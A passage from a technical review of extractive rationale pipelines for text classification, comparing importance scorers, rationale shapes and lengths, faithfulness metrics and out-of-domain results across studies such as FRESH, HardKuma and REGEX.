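Jain and colleagues tested four versions of FRESH on MultiRC, and these scored one, two, five and five points below the full-text model. Reporting only the best of the four test scores makes the pipeline look better than it is, because the full-text model had only one attempt. Choosing the version on development data and then testing it once avoids this bias.

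Training with several seeds and testing for significance help avoid mistaking random variation for a loss in accuracy. On the abstracts in Evidence Inference, FRESH with attention scores and contiguous rationales scored between 0.59 and 0.73 over five seeds. The full-text average was 0.73, so a single run could have suggested a loss of 14 points or none. A small test set also adds uncertainty. Movies has 199 test reviews in FRESH, so one point is about two reviews, and the standard error of a score near 0.95 is about 1.5 points.

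*An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* applied t-tests to five runs per system. In 9 of 12 pairings of training data with unfamiliar test data, the joint design did not differ significantly from the full-text LSTM. The joint design may still have been less accurate in those pairings, since a t-test on five runs can fail to detect a difference of several points. A t-test over seeds also accounts only for the randomness of training. Comparing the two models text by text is necessary to account for the choice of test texts.

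Comparing the selector's rationales with random ones of equal length shows whether the selector contributes anything. If a text repeats its evidence, almost any extract will do, so a small loss of accuracy is little evidence of a good scoring method. Jain and colleagues included this control in their test with human readers, who chose the right label for 84% of film reviews from random contiguous extracts and 92% from FRESH's. On MultiRC the figures were 65% and 69%, so the selection helped readers very little. Training a predictor on random extracts would provide the same check for the network.

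Tasks with a question also need a question-only baseline, a model that never receives the text. It shows whether a predictor could be inferring the answer from the question, as Lehman and colleagues' network did. This can also happen with Paranjape and colleagues' system and with FRESH, since neither removes words from the question. If the question-only model scores Q, the text contributes only F − Q, so F − Q is a better denominator for the relative price than F − M. A pipeline that scores Q has lost the text's entire contribution, even if Q is well above the majority-class score.

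### How far baselines drift

A measured loss in accuracy is meaningful only if the scores for the full-text model and the pipeline come from the same experiment. In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained full-text models on four of the FRESH datasets, with the same numbers of training and test texts and the same types of encoder as in FRESH. Their scores for SST and AG News were within a point of the FRESH scores, but their model reached 0.83 on the Evidence Inference abstracts, compared with the 0.73 reported by Jain and colleagues.

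| Source of the full-text score | MultiRC | Evidence Inference (abstracts) | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| DeYoung and colleagues | 0.655 | – | 0.970 |
| Paranjape and colleagues (weighted F1) | 0.668 | – | 0.910 |
| Chrysostomou and Aletras | 0.732 | 0.830 | – |

The ten-point gap probably comes from differences in training. Jain and colleagues trained only the top two layers of each encoder. Chrysostomou and Aletras mention no such restriction, and they used a different learning rate and fewer passes through the data.

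The best version of FRESH scored 0.68 on these abstracts, which is a loss of five points against a full-text score of 0.73 but 15 against 0.83. Neither figure shows how much accuracy the pipeline would lose with better training, because the predictor might improve too. On MultiRC, the full-text scores in the table differ by almost eight points, while the best version of FRESH lost only one. Subtracting one paper's pipeline score from another paper's full-text score can therefore give a difference unrelated to the rationale.

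### Keep-and-retrain and remove-and-retrain

Keep-and-retrain, a test of importance scores, also trains a new classifier on the highest-scoring parts of the input. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) compared it with remove-and-retrain, which deletes those parts and trains on the rest. They used images and replaced the removed pixels with the average colour in both the training and test sets. For each of 18 scoring methods and each share of pixels replaced, they trained five networks from scratch.

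An experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, shows why retraining is necessary. A network reached 76.7% accuracy on intact images, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced and the network was not retrained. Networks trained on such altered images reached 63.5%, so most of the fall came from the images' unfamiliar look rather than from lost information. FRESH trains a new predictor on rationales for the same reason. Sufficiency scores, which measure how well a rationale preserves the original model's confidence, are computed without retraining and do not reliably predict how much accuracy a pipeline will lose.

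Keep-and-retrain was the weaker test of scoring methods. On Food 101, a collection of food photographs, networks trained on only the top 10% of pixels reached accuracies between 67% and 83%, depending on the method. For networks trained after the top 90% were removed, accuracies ranged from 8% to 83%. One method, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, reached 83.3% with its top 10% of pixels, compared with 84.5% for intact images. It also reached 83.1% with its bottom 10%, so the high accuracy with its top pixels does not show that it had found the important ones.

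The accuracy price has the same weakness, because it comes from a keep-and-retrain test. A small drop in accuracy means that the rationale is sufficient for a trained predictor, but other parts of the text might have served equally well. Removing the rationales and training another classifier on the remaining text would show how much evidence the selector left out. But Hooker and colleagues note that when several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone, so they removed pixels in steps, from 10% to 90%.

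Both tests also use a different network from the one that produced the scores. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that remove-and-retrain therefore shows which inputs matter for a model's accuracy, not which ones mattered for a specific prediction. This is a serious limitation for explaining the original network, but it matters less for a pipeline, where people will use the retrained predictor.

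## Choosing the importance score and the shape of the rationale

Once the support model is ready, a builder has to choose how to score words and whether to keep scattered words or one unbroken span. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, by George Chrysostomou and Nikolaos Aletras, compares these choices most fully. They built FRESH pipelines with five scoring methods and both rationale shapes, used BERT for the support model and the predictor, and averaged each result over five random seeds.

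The data are six collections of reviews. SST, IMDB and Yelp label each review positive or negative. The other three contain Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments, and add a "neutral" label. Between 87% and 94% of the Amazon test reviews are positive. Always answering "positive" would still give a macro F1 of only 31 or 32 out of 100, and even the full-text models score only about 70.

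The researchers fixed the rationale length in advance, at 2% of the text for IMDB, 10% for Yelp and 20% for the other four datasets. For a text of average length, that leaves about five words of an IMDB review, 15 words of a Yelp review and three words of an SST sentence.

### Five ways to score a word

The comparison includes attention weights and input times gradient, both described above, and three more scorers.

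Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its own gradient. If a(w) is the weight on word w and p is the probability of the predicted label, the score is

s(w) = a(w) · ∂p/∂a(w)

A word with a weight of 0.20 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.02, while a word with a weight of 0.08 and a gradient of 0.9 scores 0.072. A word with a large weight therefore gets a low score if changing that weight would hardly affect the output.

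Integrated gradients extends input times gradient. It starts from a blank input in which every word vector is zero, moves in a straight line to the real text, and averages the gradient along the way:

s(w) = x(w) · ∫₀¹ g(w, t) dt

Here x(w) is the word's vector, and g(w, t) is the gradient of p with respect to that vector when all the vectors in the text are multiplied by t. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a few dozen steps.

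DeepLift also compares the text with a blank input, but without the intermediate steps. It measures how much each neuron's activation differs between the two inputs and uses these differences to divide the change in the output among the words.

A toy model with a single input x and the output p = min(x, 1) shows why comparing with a blank input, x = 0, might help. At x = 2 the output is at its maximum, so the gradient is 0 and input times gradient gives a score of 0. The gradient is 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and 0 between x = 1 and x = 2, so it averages 0.5 and integrated gradients gives 2 × 0.5 = 1. DeepLift also gives 1, because the output is 1 higher than for the blank input. A long review with many complaints can put a classifier in a similar state, where a small change to any one complaint has almost no effect on the label.

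### The scorer matters more than the dataset

The table shows macro F1 for predictors that received the top-k words, tested on the same kind of review they trained on.

| Dataset and length | Full text | Scaled attention | DeepLift | Attention | Integrated gradients | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 20% | 90.1 | 87.7 | 84.4 | 81.1 | 76.8 | 76.3 |
| IMDB, 2% | 91.1 | 87.9 | 87.2 | 80.4 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
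| Yelp, 10% | 96.9 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 90.4 | 71.9 | 70.5 |
| Digital music, 20% | 70.6 | 66.1 | 65.8 | 63.4 | – | 51.9 |
| Pantry, 20% | 70.2 | 67.3 | 67.2 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 48.6 |
| Instruments, 20% | 71.5 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 62.1 | 48.6 | 45.6 |

The dash replaces a published score of 65.8 that has the same mean and standard deviation as DeepLift's, probably because of a copying error.

With scaled attention, the accuracy loss ranges only from 1.7 points on instruments to 4.5 on digital music. Changing the scorer on a single dataset has a much larger effect. The best and worst scorers are 11.4 points apart on SST and 28.2 points apart on IMDB. Five words chosen by scaled attention lose only 3.2 points on IMDB, so the much larger loss with integrated gradients doesn't show that five words are too few to classify a film review.

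DeepLift comes within a point of scaled attention on every dataset except SST. Plain attention is 2.7 to 7.7 points behind scaled attention but still well ahead of input times gradient, which largely agrees with Jain and colleagues' findings on attention and gradients.

Integrated gradients should avoid the problem in the toy example, yet it is hardly better than input times gradient, so flat gradients are unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores. Chrysostomou and Aletras provide another clue by comparing the top 2% of words in IMDB reviews according to two support models, one trained on IMDB and the other on SST. The two models agreed on 43% of the words with both input times gradient and integrated gradients, 15% with DeepLift, 13% with scaled attention and 2% with random scores.

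The scorers that agreed most between models produced the worst predictors here. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that low agreement reflects less dependence on accidental patterns in the training data. A simpler possible explanation is that input times gradient and integrated gradients both multiply by the word's vector, which probably changes little when BERT learns a new task. Their rankings could then depend more on the vector than on what the model learned about reviews.

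*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) partly supports this explanation. It tested scorers on models trained on texts with missing words. Input times gradient still appeared to be the worst, while the gradient alone did much better. The paper also proposes trying integrated gradients without the multiplication. However, ordinary integrated gradients, which includes the multiplication, also did much better than input times gradient, so the multiplication cannot be the whole explanation.

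### Scattered words or one span

Scattered words can lose the relations that give them meaning. For example, from the invented sentence "I did not find it funny or moving, but my children loved it", a top-k rule might keep "funny moving loved", which looks like praise. Adding "not" on its own would hardly help, because the rationale wouldn't show which word it negated. The span "did not find it funny" keeps the negation together with the word it negates.

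Despite this argument for spans, the scorers that work well get better results with scattered words. The next table gives the scores for contiguous rationales of the same length, with the change from top-k in brackets.

| Dataset | Scaled attention | DeepLift | Attention | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 87.1 (−0.6) | 79.7 (−4.7) | 80.7 (−0.4) | 77.8 (+1.5) |
| IMDB | 83.2 (−4.7) | 82.5 (−4.7) | 75.6 (−4.8) | 62.7 (+2.9) |
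| Yelp | 91.8 (−2.2) | 89.0 (−4.6) | 81.7 (−8.7) | 81.8 (+11.3) |
| Digital music | 65.8 (−0.3) | 59.5 (−6.3) | 60.1 (−3.3) | 55.9 (+4.0) |
| Pantry | 63.5 (−3.8) | 58.0 (−9.2) | 62.0 (−0.6) | 50.0 (+1.4) |
| Instruments | 66.3 (−3.5) | 60.9 (−8.8) | 52.2 (−9.9) | 53.4 (+7.8) |

A likely reason is that sentiment depends heavily on single words such as "wonderful" and "inept", which need little context. Five scattered words from an IMDB review can express five different opinions, while a five-word span usually covers only one. An SST sentence often contains a single opinion, and scaled attention loses almost nothing there by switching to spans.

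Input times gradient works better with spans than with individually selected words on all six datasets. If its scores for individual words are noisy, summing them over neighbouring words averages out some of the noise. A span also guarantees the predictor a readable phrase, while the top words from a noisy scorer may be close to a random sample.

The study's most striking result for spans is unreliable. It reports that integrated gradients on IMDB rose from 59.7 with top-k words to 82.5 with a span, almost level with scaled attention, and concludes that some scorers suit one shape and some the other. But 82.5, with a standard deviation of 0.8, is also DeepLift's result on IMDB. In the published table of contiguous results, all 18 entries for integrated gradients repeat the mean and standard deviation of another scorer in the same row, so the true scores for integrated gradients with spans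 are unknown. The gains for input times gradient do not have this problem, but its gain on IMDB is only 2.9 points, compared with the 22.8 reported for integrated gradients.

Very short spans can lose meaning as well. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tested two extraction methods on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. One method kept only unbroken spans of at least five tokens, a rule that ignores clause boundaries. The output included fragments such as "stated that, based", and a legal expert noticed that the cuts sometimes removed critical terms just before or after the selected words.

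Selecting whole sentences avoids such cuts. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measured how much different explanations of a Llama model's outputs helped DeepSeek-R1, a language model acting as a judge. Explanations built from important sentences raised the judge's F1 by 4.1 points, while those built from isolated tokens lowered it by 0.7. Unlike the predictor in FRESH, the judge was a general model with no special training on word lists. Sentences are also too large a unit for many short texts. Each SST text is one sentence, so a selector that keeps whole sentences would have nothing to cut.

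### Whether faithfulness scores can predict the best scorer

Training a predictor for every combination of scorer and shape takes time, so a quick test on the support model would be useful. The usual candidates are sufficiency, described above, and comprehensiveness, which measures how much the support model's confidence drops when it receives the input without the rationale.

Chrysostomou and Aletras used versions that correct for the confidence a model has without any text. Let p(x) be the model's confidence in its predicted label given the full text, p(r) given the rationale, p(x∖r) given the text without the rationale, and p(0) given a blank input. Then

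sufficiency = (p(r) − p(0)) / (p(x) − p(0))

comprehensiveness = (p(x) − p(x∖r)) / (p(x) − p(0))

If confidence rises above p(x) after text is removed, it counts as unchanged. Suppose p(x) is 0.95, p(r) is 0.80, p(x∖r) is 0.77 and p(0) is 0.50. Sufficiency is then 0.30/0.45 = 0.67, and comprehensiveness is 0.18/0.45 = 0.40. The researchers averaged each measure over rationales of 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text.

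They then checked whether scorers with higher sufficiency or comprehensiveness also produced better predictors. For each of 18 pairings of training and test data, they computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and −1 if one reverses the other. For sufficiency, the correlation ranged from 0.97 on SST to −0.67 for pipelines trained on Yelp and tested on SST. For comprehensiveness, it ranged from 0.92 to −0.67. Only four of the 36 correlations were statistically significant, and about two would pass a 5% threshold by chance.

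The lack of significance is weak evidence, because each ranking contains only a few scorers and almost any disagreement in their order prevents a significant result. Most of the correlations were positive. On all six datasets, scaled attention had the highest sufficiency and comprehensiveness when training and test data matched, and it also produced the best top-k predictor. Choosing a scorer by either measure would therefore have been right each time.

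A builder who chose importance scores by sufficiency and comprehensiveness would also have rejected DeepLift, sometimes for no good reason. On pantry reviews, DeepLift had a sufficiency of 0.19 and a comprehensiveness of 0.15, both lower than random word scores (0.25 and 0.20). But the predictor trained on the words it selected scored 67.2, against 67.3 for scaled attention. Those words had little effect on the support model, which was trained on whole reviews, but a new predictor learned to classify them almost as well as any others.

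Other comparisons also rank scorers differently from the FRESH results. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) found DeepLift among the worst scorers on sufficiency and comprehensiveness in four datasets and recommended integrated gradients, but DeepLift ranks above integrated gradients in FRESH pipelines. *ICE* (2026) tested large language models without retraining and found attention ahead of gradient scores on short SST-2 sentences, but level with them on long IMDB reviews. In the FRESH results, attention leads input times gradient by 4.8 points on SST and 20.6 on IMDB. Both comparisons used different models and rationale lengths from the FRESH experiments, but neither would have helped someone choose a scorer for an IMDB pipeline.

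In the court cases, sufficiency failed even as a guide to the same classifier's accuracy. Namazov and colleagues gave their classifier only the extracted words, without retraining it:

| Method | Sufficiency | Macro F1 from the rationale alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Scaled attention | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.58 |

MaRC unsurprisingly has the highest sufficiency, since it searches for a mask that hides as much text as possible while preserving the model's prediction. Plain attention had a sufficiency close to that of random words, yet its F1 score came nearest to the full-text score of 0.77. One reason is that sufficiency depends on the classifier's confidence, which can fall a long way without changing the label. The methods also selected different amounts of text, so their F1 scores are not directly comparable. The scores still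 suggest that scaled attention's lead on reviews may not extend to long legal documents.

Chrysostomou and Aletras, in their work on flexible rationales, proposed choosing the scorer separately for each text. Their program extracts one candidate rationale per scorer, masks each candidate, and keeps the one whose masking changes the model's output probabilities most. It can choose between top-k and contiguous rationales in the same way. Across four datasets, the chosen rationales were significantly more comprehensive than those of any single scorer, and significantly more sufficient in 18 of 24 comparisons.

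Higher comprehensiveness is expected, since the program selects for nearly the same quantity. The experiment did not include training a predictor on the chosen rationales, so it does not show whether they would reduce the accuracy loss. When Namazov and colleagues applied a modified version to the court cases, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.60 using the resulting rationales, well below the 0.73 for plain attention. For now, the reliable way to compare scorers is to train a predictor for each one and test it on development data.

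### Unfamiliar reviews

A pipeline may also have to handle texts unlike its training data. To test this, Chrysostomou and Aletras trained each pipeline on one collection and then, without retraining, used it to classify reviews from two others. They did the same with HardKuma, the jointly trained model of Bastings and colleagues, and compared it with a full-text LSTM. The FRESH column in the table is for top-k rationales from scaled attention.

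| Trained on → tested on | Full-text BERT | FRESH | Loss | Full-text LSTM | HardKuma | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST → IMDB | 84.3 | 81.8 | 2.5 | 71.9 | 65.7 | 6.2 |
| SST → Yelp | 87.9 | 88.1 | −0.2 | 68.7 | 67.7 | 1.0 |
| IMDB → SST | 85.8 | 80.9 | 4.9 | 77.5 | 73.6 | 3.9 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 91.0 | 87.8 | 3.2 | 41.0 | 47.2 | −6.2 |
| Yelp → SST | 86.8 | 59.3 | 27.5 | 80.4 | 72.4 | 8.0 |
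| Yelp → IMDB | 88.6 | 78.0 | 10.6 | 84.5 | 73.3 | 11.2 |
| Music → instruments | 61.2 | 58.0 | 3.2 | 54.2 | 53.3 | 0.9 |
| Music → pantry | 64.6 | 59.1 | 5.5 | 55.3 | 54.7 | 0.6 |
| Pantry → music | 59.5 | 57.7 | 1.8 | 50.9 | 51.0 | −0.1 |
| Pantry → instruments | 64.5 | 63.8 | 0.7 | 55.9 | 57.4 | −1.5 |
| Instruments → music | 61.3 | 60.0 | 1.3 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 0.6 |
| Instruments → pantry | 68.2 | 64.5 | 3.7 | 61.1 | 59.5 | 1.6 |

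FRESH with scaled attention or DeepLift did not differ significantly from full-text BERT in five of the 12 pairs: SST to Yelp, music to instruments, instruments to music, and both pantry pairs. HardKuma did not differ significantly from its full-text baseline in nine pairs, but that baseline was an LSTM, which is weaker than BERT. FRESH scored higher than HardKuma in every pair except Yelp to SST. One of HardKuma's nine pairs was SST to IMDB, where it averaged 6.2 points below the LSTM. The test found no significant difference there because HardKuma's standard deviation over five runs was 15.1.

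Pipelines trained on Yelp did worst. When tested on SST, the Yelp pipeline with scaled attention scored 59.3, the lowest result for any of the five importance scorers, although scaled attention had the highest sufficiency and comprehensiveness on that dataset. Its predictor was also badly overconfident, with a calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right) of 33.5 points, compared with 8.5 for full-text BERT.

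The selector may have picked words that matter in restaurant reviews but not in film reviews. In the SST sentence "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the support model trained on Yelp concentrated on "behavior", while the models trained on film reviews also highlighted "funny". Yelp has 476,000 training reviews, and SST has 6,920. Chrysostomou and Aletras suspect that HardKuma learned more domain-specific patterns from the larger collection, and the same could be true of FRESH.

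A change in rationale length may have contributed too. The researchers used the length set for the test collection, so a predictor trained on about 15 words per Yelp review received about three words per SST sentence and five per IMDB review, the two pairs with the largest losses. Length also explains why an IMDB pipeline using input times gradient scored only 59.8 on IMDB but 69.6 on SST and 69.0 on Yelp. It could keep 20% of the words on SST and 10% on Yelp, compared with 2% on IMDB.

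Texts can also differ from the training data because they are newer. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, trained pipelines on older texts from six collections and tested them on newer ones. Most lost little accuracy, but HardKuma's accuracy fell from 85% on the original AG News test set to 77% on articles from early 2008, after training on articles from 2004 to 2006. They consider HardKuma reliable on later texts only if it matches the full-text model on texts from the training period. They too found that scorers' results were inconsistent between faithfulness tests and FRESH.

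### Training the support model for better scores

Importance scores depend on the support model as well as on the formula. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, changed how the support model learns and kept the five scorers. Their method, REGEX, adds three terms to the usual classification loss:

L = L(class) + 0.01 L(gradient) + 0.5 L(adversarial) + 0.01 L(attention)

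The gradient term penalises large gradients with respect to the word vectors, so that small changes to the text have less effect on the loss. For the adversarial term, the program searches for the tiny change to the vectors that most alters the output, and training reduces that effect. The attention term pulls the attention weights towards the scores from integrated gradients, both for the original text and for a copy with the lowest-scoring 15% of words masked. Training takes 2.1 times as long, but classifying a text takes no longer.

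An ordinary BERT predictor then learned from the top-k words, using the same rationale lengths as the 2022 study. The table compares the best of the five scorers before and after the change.

| Dataset | Full text, ordinary | Full text, REGEX | Best pipeline, ordinary | Best pipeline, REGEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 90.1 | 89.7 | 87.7 | 88.9 |
| IMDB | 91.1 | 91.3 | 87.9 | 88.9 |
| Yelp | 96.9 | 96.1 | 94.0 | 97.1 |
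| Digital music | 70.6 | 72.4 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
| Pantry | 70.2 | 71.3 | 67.3 | 68.0 |
| Instruments | 71.5 | 72.9 | 69.8 | 70.7 |

With DeepLift, the pipeline scored 97.1 on Yelp using a tenth of the words, slightly above the ordinary full-text model's 96.9. On the other five datasets, it still lost 0.8 to 2.7 points, down from between 1.7 and 4.5. The REGEX support model, also a full-text classifier, scored higher than the ordinary one on the Amazon reviews. Compared with the support model, the pipeline still lost 4.5 points on digital music.

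Some of the improvement may come from longer training rather than better importance scores. The ordinary results come from the 2022 study, which trained its predictors for five passes through the data, while Li and colleagues trained theirs for ten. The new method also did not help every scorer. With plain attention, the predictor's score on Yelp fell from 90.4 to 87.1. The published results for integrated gradients are identical to those for input times gradient in every row, so we can't tell from them how well integrated gradients works in a pipeline.

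The experiment also adds to the evidence that sufficiency is a poor guide to accuracy. On pantry reviews, REGEX raised DeepLift's sufficiency from 0.19 to 0.82, but the predictor's score rose only from 67.2 to 68.0.

The largest gain was on unfamiliar text. With scaled attention, the pipeline trained on Yelp rose from 59.3 to 82.0 on SST, cutting its gap with ordinary full-text BERT from 27.5 points to 4.8. It still kept only 20% of each sentence, so three words were usually enough to classify an SST sentence. The original pipeline had probably failed mainly because it selected the wrong words.

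## Choosing how much text to keep

The figure of three words per SST sentence comes from a rule that Jain and colleagues set for FRESH. For datasets in which annotators had marked evidence, the researchers kept the average share of text marked, rounded to the nearest 10%. For the other datasets, they kept 20% of the text.

| Dataset | Share marked by annotators | Share kept | Tokens kept in an average text |
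|---|---|---|---|
| SST | – | 20% | 3 |
| AG News | – | 20% | 6 |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts) | 10% | 10% | 35 |
| MultiRC | 18% | 20% | 60 |
| Movies | 31% | 30% | 230 |

The 31% for Movies is the average share of text that annotators marked in the test reviews. In the training reviews they marked only 9%, so the same rule applied to the training data would have given 10%. FRESH's one-point loss on Movies was therefore measured with a much longer rationale than a builder with only the training marks would have chosen. The marked share also varies widely between texts. In one MultiRC test passage, the marked evidence covers 56% of the text, so a 20% rationale has to leave out most of it.

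The percentage of text kept is a poor guide to how many words the predictor receives. Keeping 2% of an IMDB review leaves about five words, while keeping 20% of an SST sentence leaves only about three. The problem is worst for very short texts. Chrysostomou and Aletras give the example of an SST sentence that calls a film "just incredibly dull". A 20% rationale for it is one word long, and selecting by attention kept "incredibly", which could just as well introduce praise.

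The jointly trained HardKuma learns how much text to keep. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, it kept 57% of the words on SST, 7% on Yelp and 2% on IMDB. The version trained on Yelp kept about 11 words per review on both Yelp and IMDB, although the reviews differ in length, so it had apparently learned something closer to a word count than a proportion. The version trained on SST, however, kept about ten words of an SST sentence and around 90 of an IMDB review.

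### How the price changes with length

Keeping more text usually reduces the loss in accuracy. Jain and colleagues ran FRESH at two rationale lengths on each of their five datasets and concluded that it remains effective under tight length limits. But two lengths per dataset are too few to show how short a rationale can get before the loss starts to grow.

Paranjape and colleagues varied the target share of sentences to keep on FEVER. As the share increased, accuracy rose, but agreement with the gold rationales fell because people had marked little text. Keeping 20% of the sentences lowered accuracy by 4.8 points.

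Their side experiments on the development set suggest that the curve is fairly flat. One variant, which learned what share of the sentences to keep under an extra penalty on length, kept 14% and scored 85.6, the same as the main system with 20%. Another kept 96% and scored only about three points more. These systems had different training objectives, so their scores are not strictly points on one curve.

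Paranjape and colleagues tried keeping from 5% to 50% of the text. They tuned for agreement with the passages people had marked, so their rationales were probably shorter than if they had tuned for accuracy.

Experiments on images give a more detailed curve. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) trained selectors and predictors jointly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used three sizes of vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches (196 here). The table gives the average loss over ten runs, in points of accuracy, relative to the same network given the whole image.

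| Target share of patches | Largest model | Middle model | Smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 27.8 | 33.4 |
| 15% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 17.1 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| 35% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| 45% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 55% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 65% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The largest model's curve is nearly level from 15% to 35% and then falls slowly. The smallest model needs about 55% of the patches to match the largest model at 15%. So a length that suits one model can be far too short for another, even on the same task.

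Missing patches explain only part of the small models' loss in accuracy. Dai and Goebel attribute much of it to joint training, in which a weak selector and a weak predictor have to learn from each other. Their main contribution, a way for a small model to learn from a larger one's rationales, reduces the loss in accuracy without changing the rationale length. FRESH trains its parts separately, so its curve may be less steep for small models.

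The losses were much smaller on text. On IMDB reviews cut to 256 tokens, Dai and Goebel's joint models kept about 10% of the tokens. Two smaller versions of BERT lost 0.8 and 1.4 points. BERT Base lost 0.2, so showing it more of a review of this length would gain almost nothing.

### When a shortened review did better

Researchers knew long before BERT that much of a film review can be removed without making it harder to classify. In *A Sentimental Education*, Pang and Lee (2004) used 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, the collection behind the Movies dataset. They wanted to remove plot summary, because a sentence about a heroine protecting "her good name" contains "good" but no opinion of the film.

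Their selector learned to separate opinion from description without using the reviews' labels. Its training data were 5,000 snippets of film reviews and 5,000 sentences from plot summaries. It kept every sentence it classified as more likely to be opinion, which left about 60% of the words. A second classifier was trained and tested on these extracts alone, as in a modern pipeline.

The effect depended on the second classifier. The accuracy of Naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence for a label, rose from 82.8% on full reviews to 86.4% on extracts. The accuracy of a support vector machine, which learns the weights of all the words together, fell from 87.15% to 86.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The support vector machine had probably already learned to give plot words little weight, so removing them helped only Naive Bayes. When Pang and Lee kept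 the descriptive sentences instead, accuracy fell to 71% for Naive Bayes and 67% for the support vector machine.

They also varied the length of the extracts by keeping the N sentences most likely to be opinion, with N from 1 to 40. For Naive Bayes, five sentences, or about 22% of the words, were almost as informative as the full review. For the support vector machine, 30 sentences gave 87.2% accuracy, slightly above the full-text score. But the average review has 32 sentences, and about half of the reviews have 30 or fewer, so many of these extracts were complete reviews.

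The choice of sentences mattered as well as their number. The last N sentences worked much better than the first N, probably because reviewers tend to begin with the plot and end with a verdict. A curve of accuracy loss against text length therefore applies to a particular selector, and a better selector can make a shorter length acceptable.

### Why an extra word can raise the price

Even a well-trained predictor can do worse with a longer top-k rationale. The longer rationale contains every word of the shorter one, but it doesn't show which words ranked highest, and that ranking can be informative.

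In an invented dataset, half the reviews are positive and half are negative, and every review contains "charming" and later "unfunny". The support model takes the rest of the review into account, so it scores "charming" highest in the positive reviews and "unfunny" highest in the negative ones. With k = 1, the predictor receives only the highest-scoring word and can label every review correctly. With k = 2, it receives "charming unfunny" every time and can do no better than chance.

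The mutual information I(Y; R₁) is 1 bit and I(Y; R₂) is 0, where Rₖ is the rationale of k words and Y is the label. The shorter rationale can be more informative because R₂ alone does not determine R₁. The ideal full-text model is still at least as accurate as any pipeline, because it can recover the ranking.

When rationales must be contiguous, the best ones of different lengths may not overlap. If four words have scores of 0.5, 0, 0.4 and 0.4, the best single word is the first, but the best two-word span is the last two.

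Accuracy on real data will seldom dip as sharply as in the invented dataset, and small dips may just be noise. In Dai and Goebel's results, the largest model did 0.3 points worse with 25% of the patches than with 15%, but single runs at 15% had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Still, a builder shouldn't assume that the accuracy loss at an untested length falls between the losses at the nearest tested lengths on either side.

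### One budget for the whole dataset

With a fixed share, a repetitive review keeps the same proportion of its words as a dense one. Jain and colleagues also tested a global budget, which lets some texts keep more words than others while holding the total constant.

For top-k rationales, the builder chooses an overall share p of words to keep and a smaller share q guaranteed to each text. Each text first keeps its highest-scoring words up to q, so that no text ends up empty. The builder then adds the highest-scoring remaining words from anywhere in the dataset until the total reaches p.

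Suppose there are two ten-word texts, with p = 30% and q = 10%, so the budget is six words. The highest scores are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05 in text A, and 0.18, 0.16, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.07 in text B. Each text keeps its top word, and the four remaining places go to the words scoring 0.30, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.12. Text A therefore keeps two words and text B keeps four.

For contiguous rationales, the program starts with each text's best span of the minimum length, then adds one word at a time. At each step, it calculates for every text how much the total score would rise from replacing the best span of k words with the best span of k + 1 words, and makes the replacement with the largest gain. This greedy procedure can miss good spans. If the words in a text score 0.5, 0 and 0.5, adding a second word gains nothing, so the program may never reach the third.

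In the main text of their paper, Jain and colleagues report that global and per-text budgets performed about the same, and their appendix says that the differences were not significant. The appendix's own results support this only for top-k rationales. There the change in F1 ranged from −1.4 to +1.2 points in nine comparisons, none of them significant. (The tenth, for attention on AG News, has no valid result.) For contiguous rationales, the global budget did worse in all ten comparisons:

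| Dataset | Gradient scores: change in points (p-value) | Attention scores: change in points (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| SST | −1.0 (0.14) | −1.3 (0.04) |
| AG News | −4.3 (below 0.001) | −2.6 (below 0.001) |
| Evidence Inference | −1.3 (0.61) | −1.5 (0.22) |
| Movies | −2.2 (0.003) | −2.3 (0.04) |
| MultiRC | −0.4 (0.22) | −0.4 (0.31) |

Five of the ten differences are significant at the 5% level. On AG News with gradient scores, FRESH already lost nine points relative to the full text, and the global budget increased the loss to about 13. One possible reason is that the average news item keeps only six words, so giving extra words to some items leaves others with a span too short to reveal the topic.

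Comparing scores across texts is also questionable, because the attention weights from one position add up to 1 over the whole text. The average weight is about 0.1 in a ten-word text and 0.025 in a forty-word one, so a shared cut-off will tend to favour words from short texts, regardless of their importance.

Jain and colleagues computed the budget over the whole test set, so the words kept from one text depended on the others. This is also a practical problem, because a deployed system usually receives one text at a time. It would need a cut-off fixed in advance from the training data, or a tagger trained on the global rationales.

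### A separate length for each text

The method that Chrysostomou and Aletras use to pick a scorer for each text can also set the length. It works as follows:

1. Score every word and set a maximum length N.
2. For each k from 1 to N, mask the k highest-scoring words, or the best span of k words.
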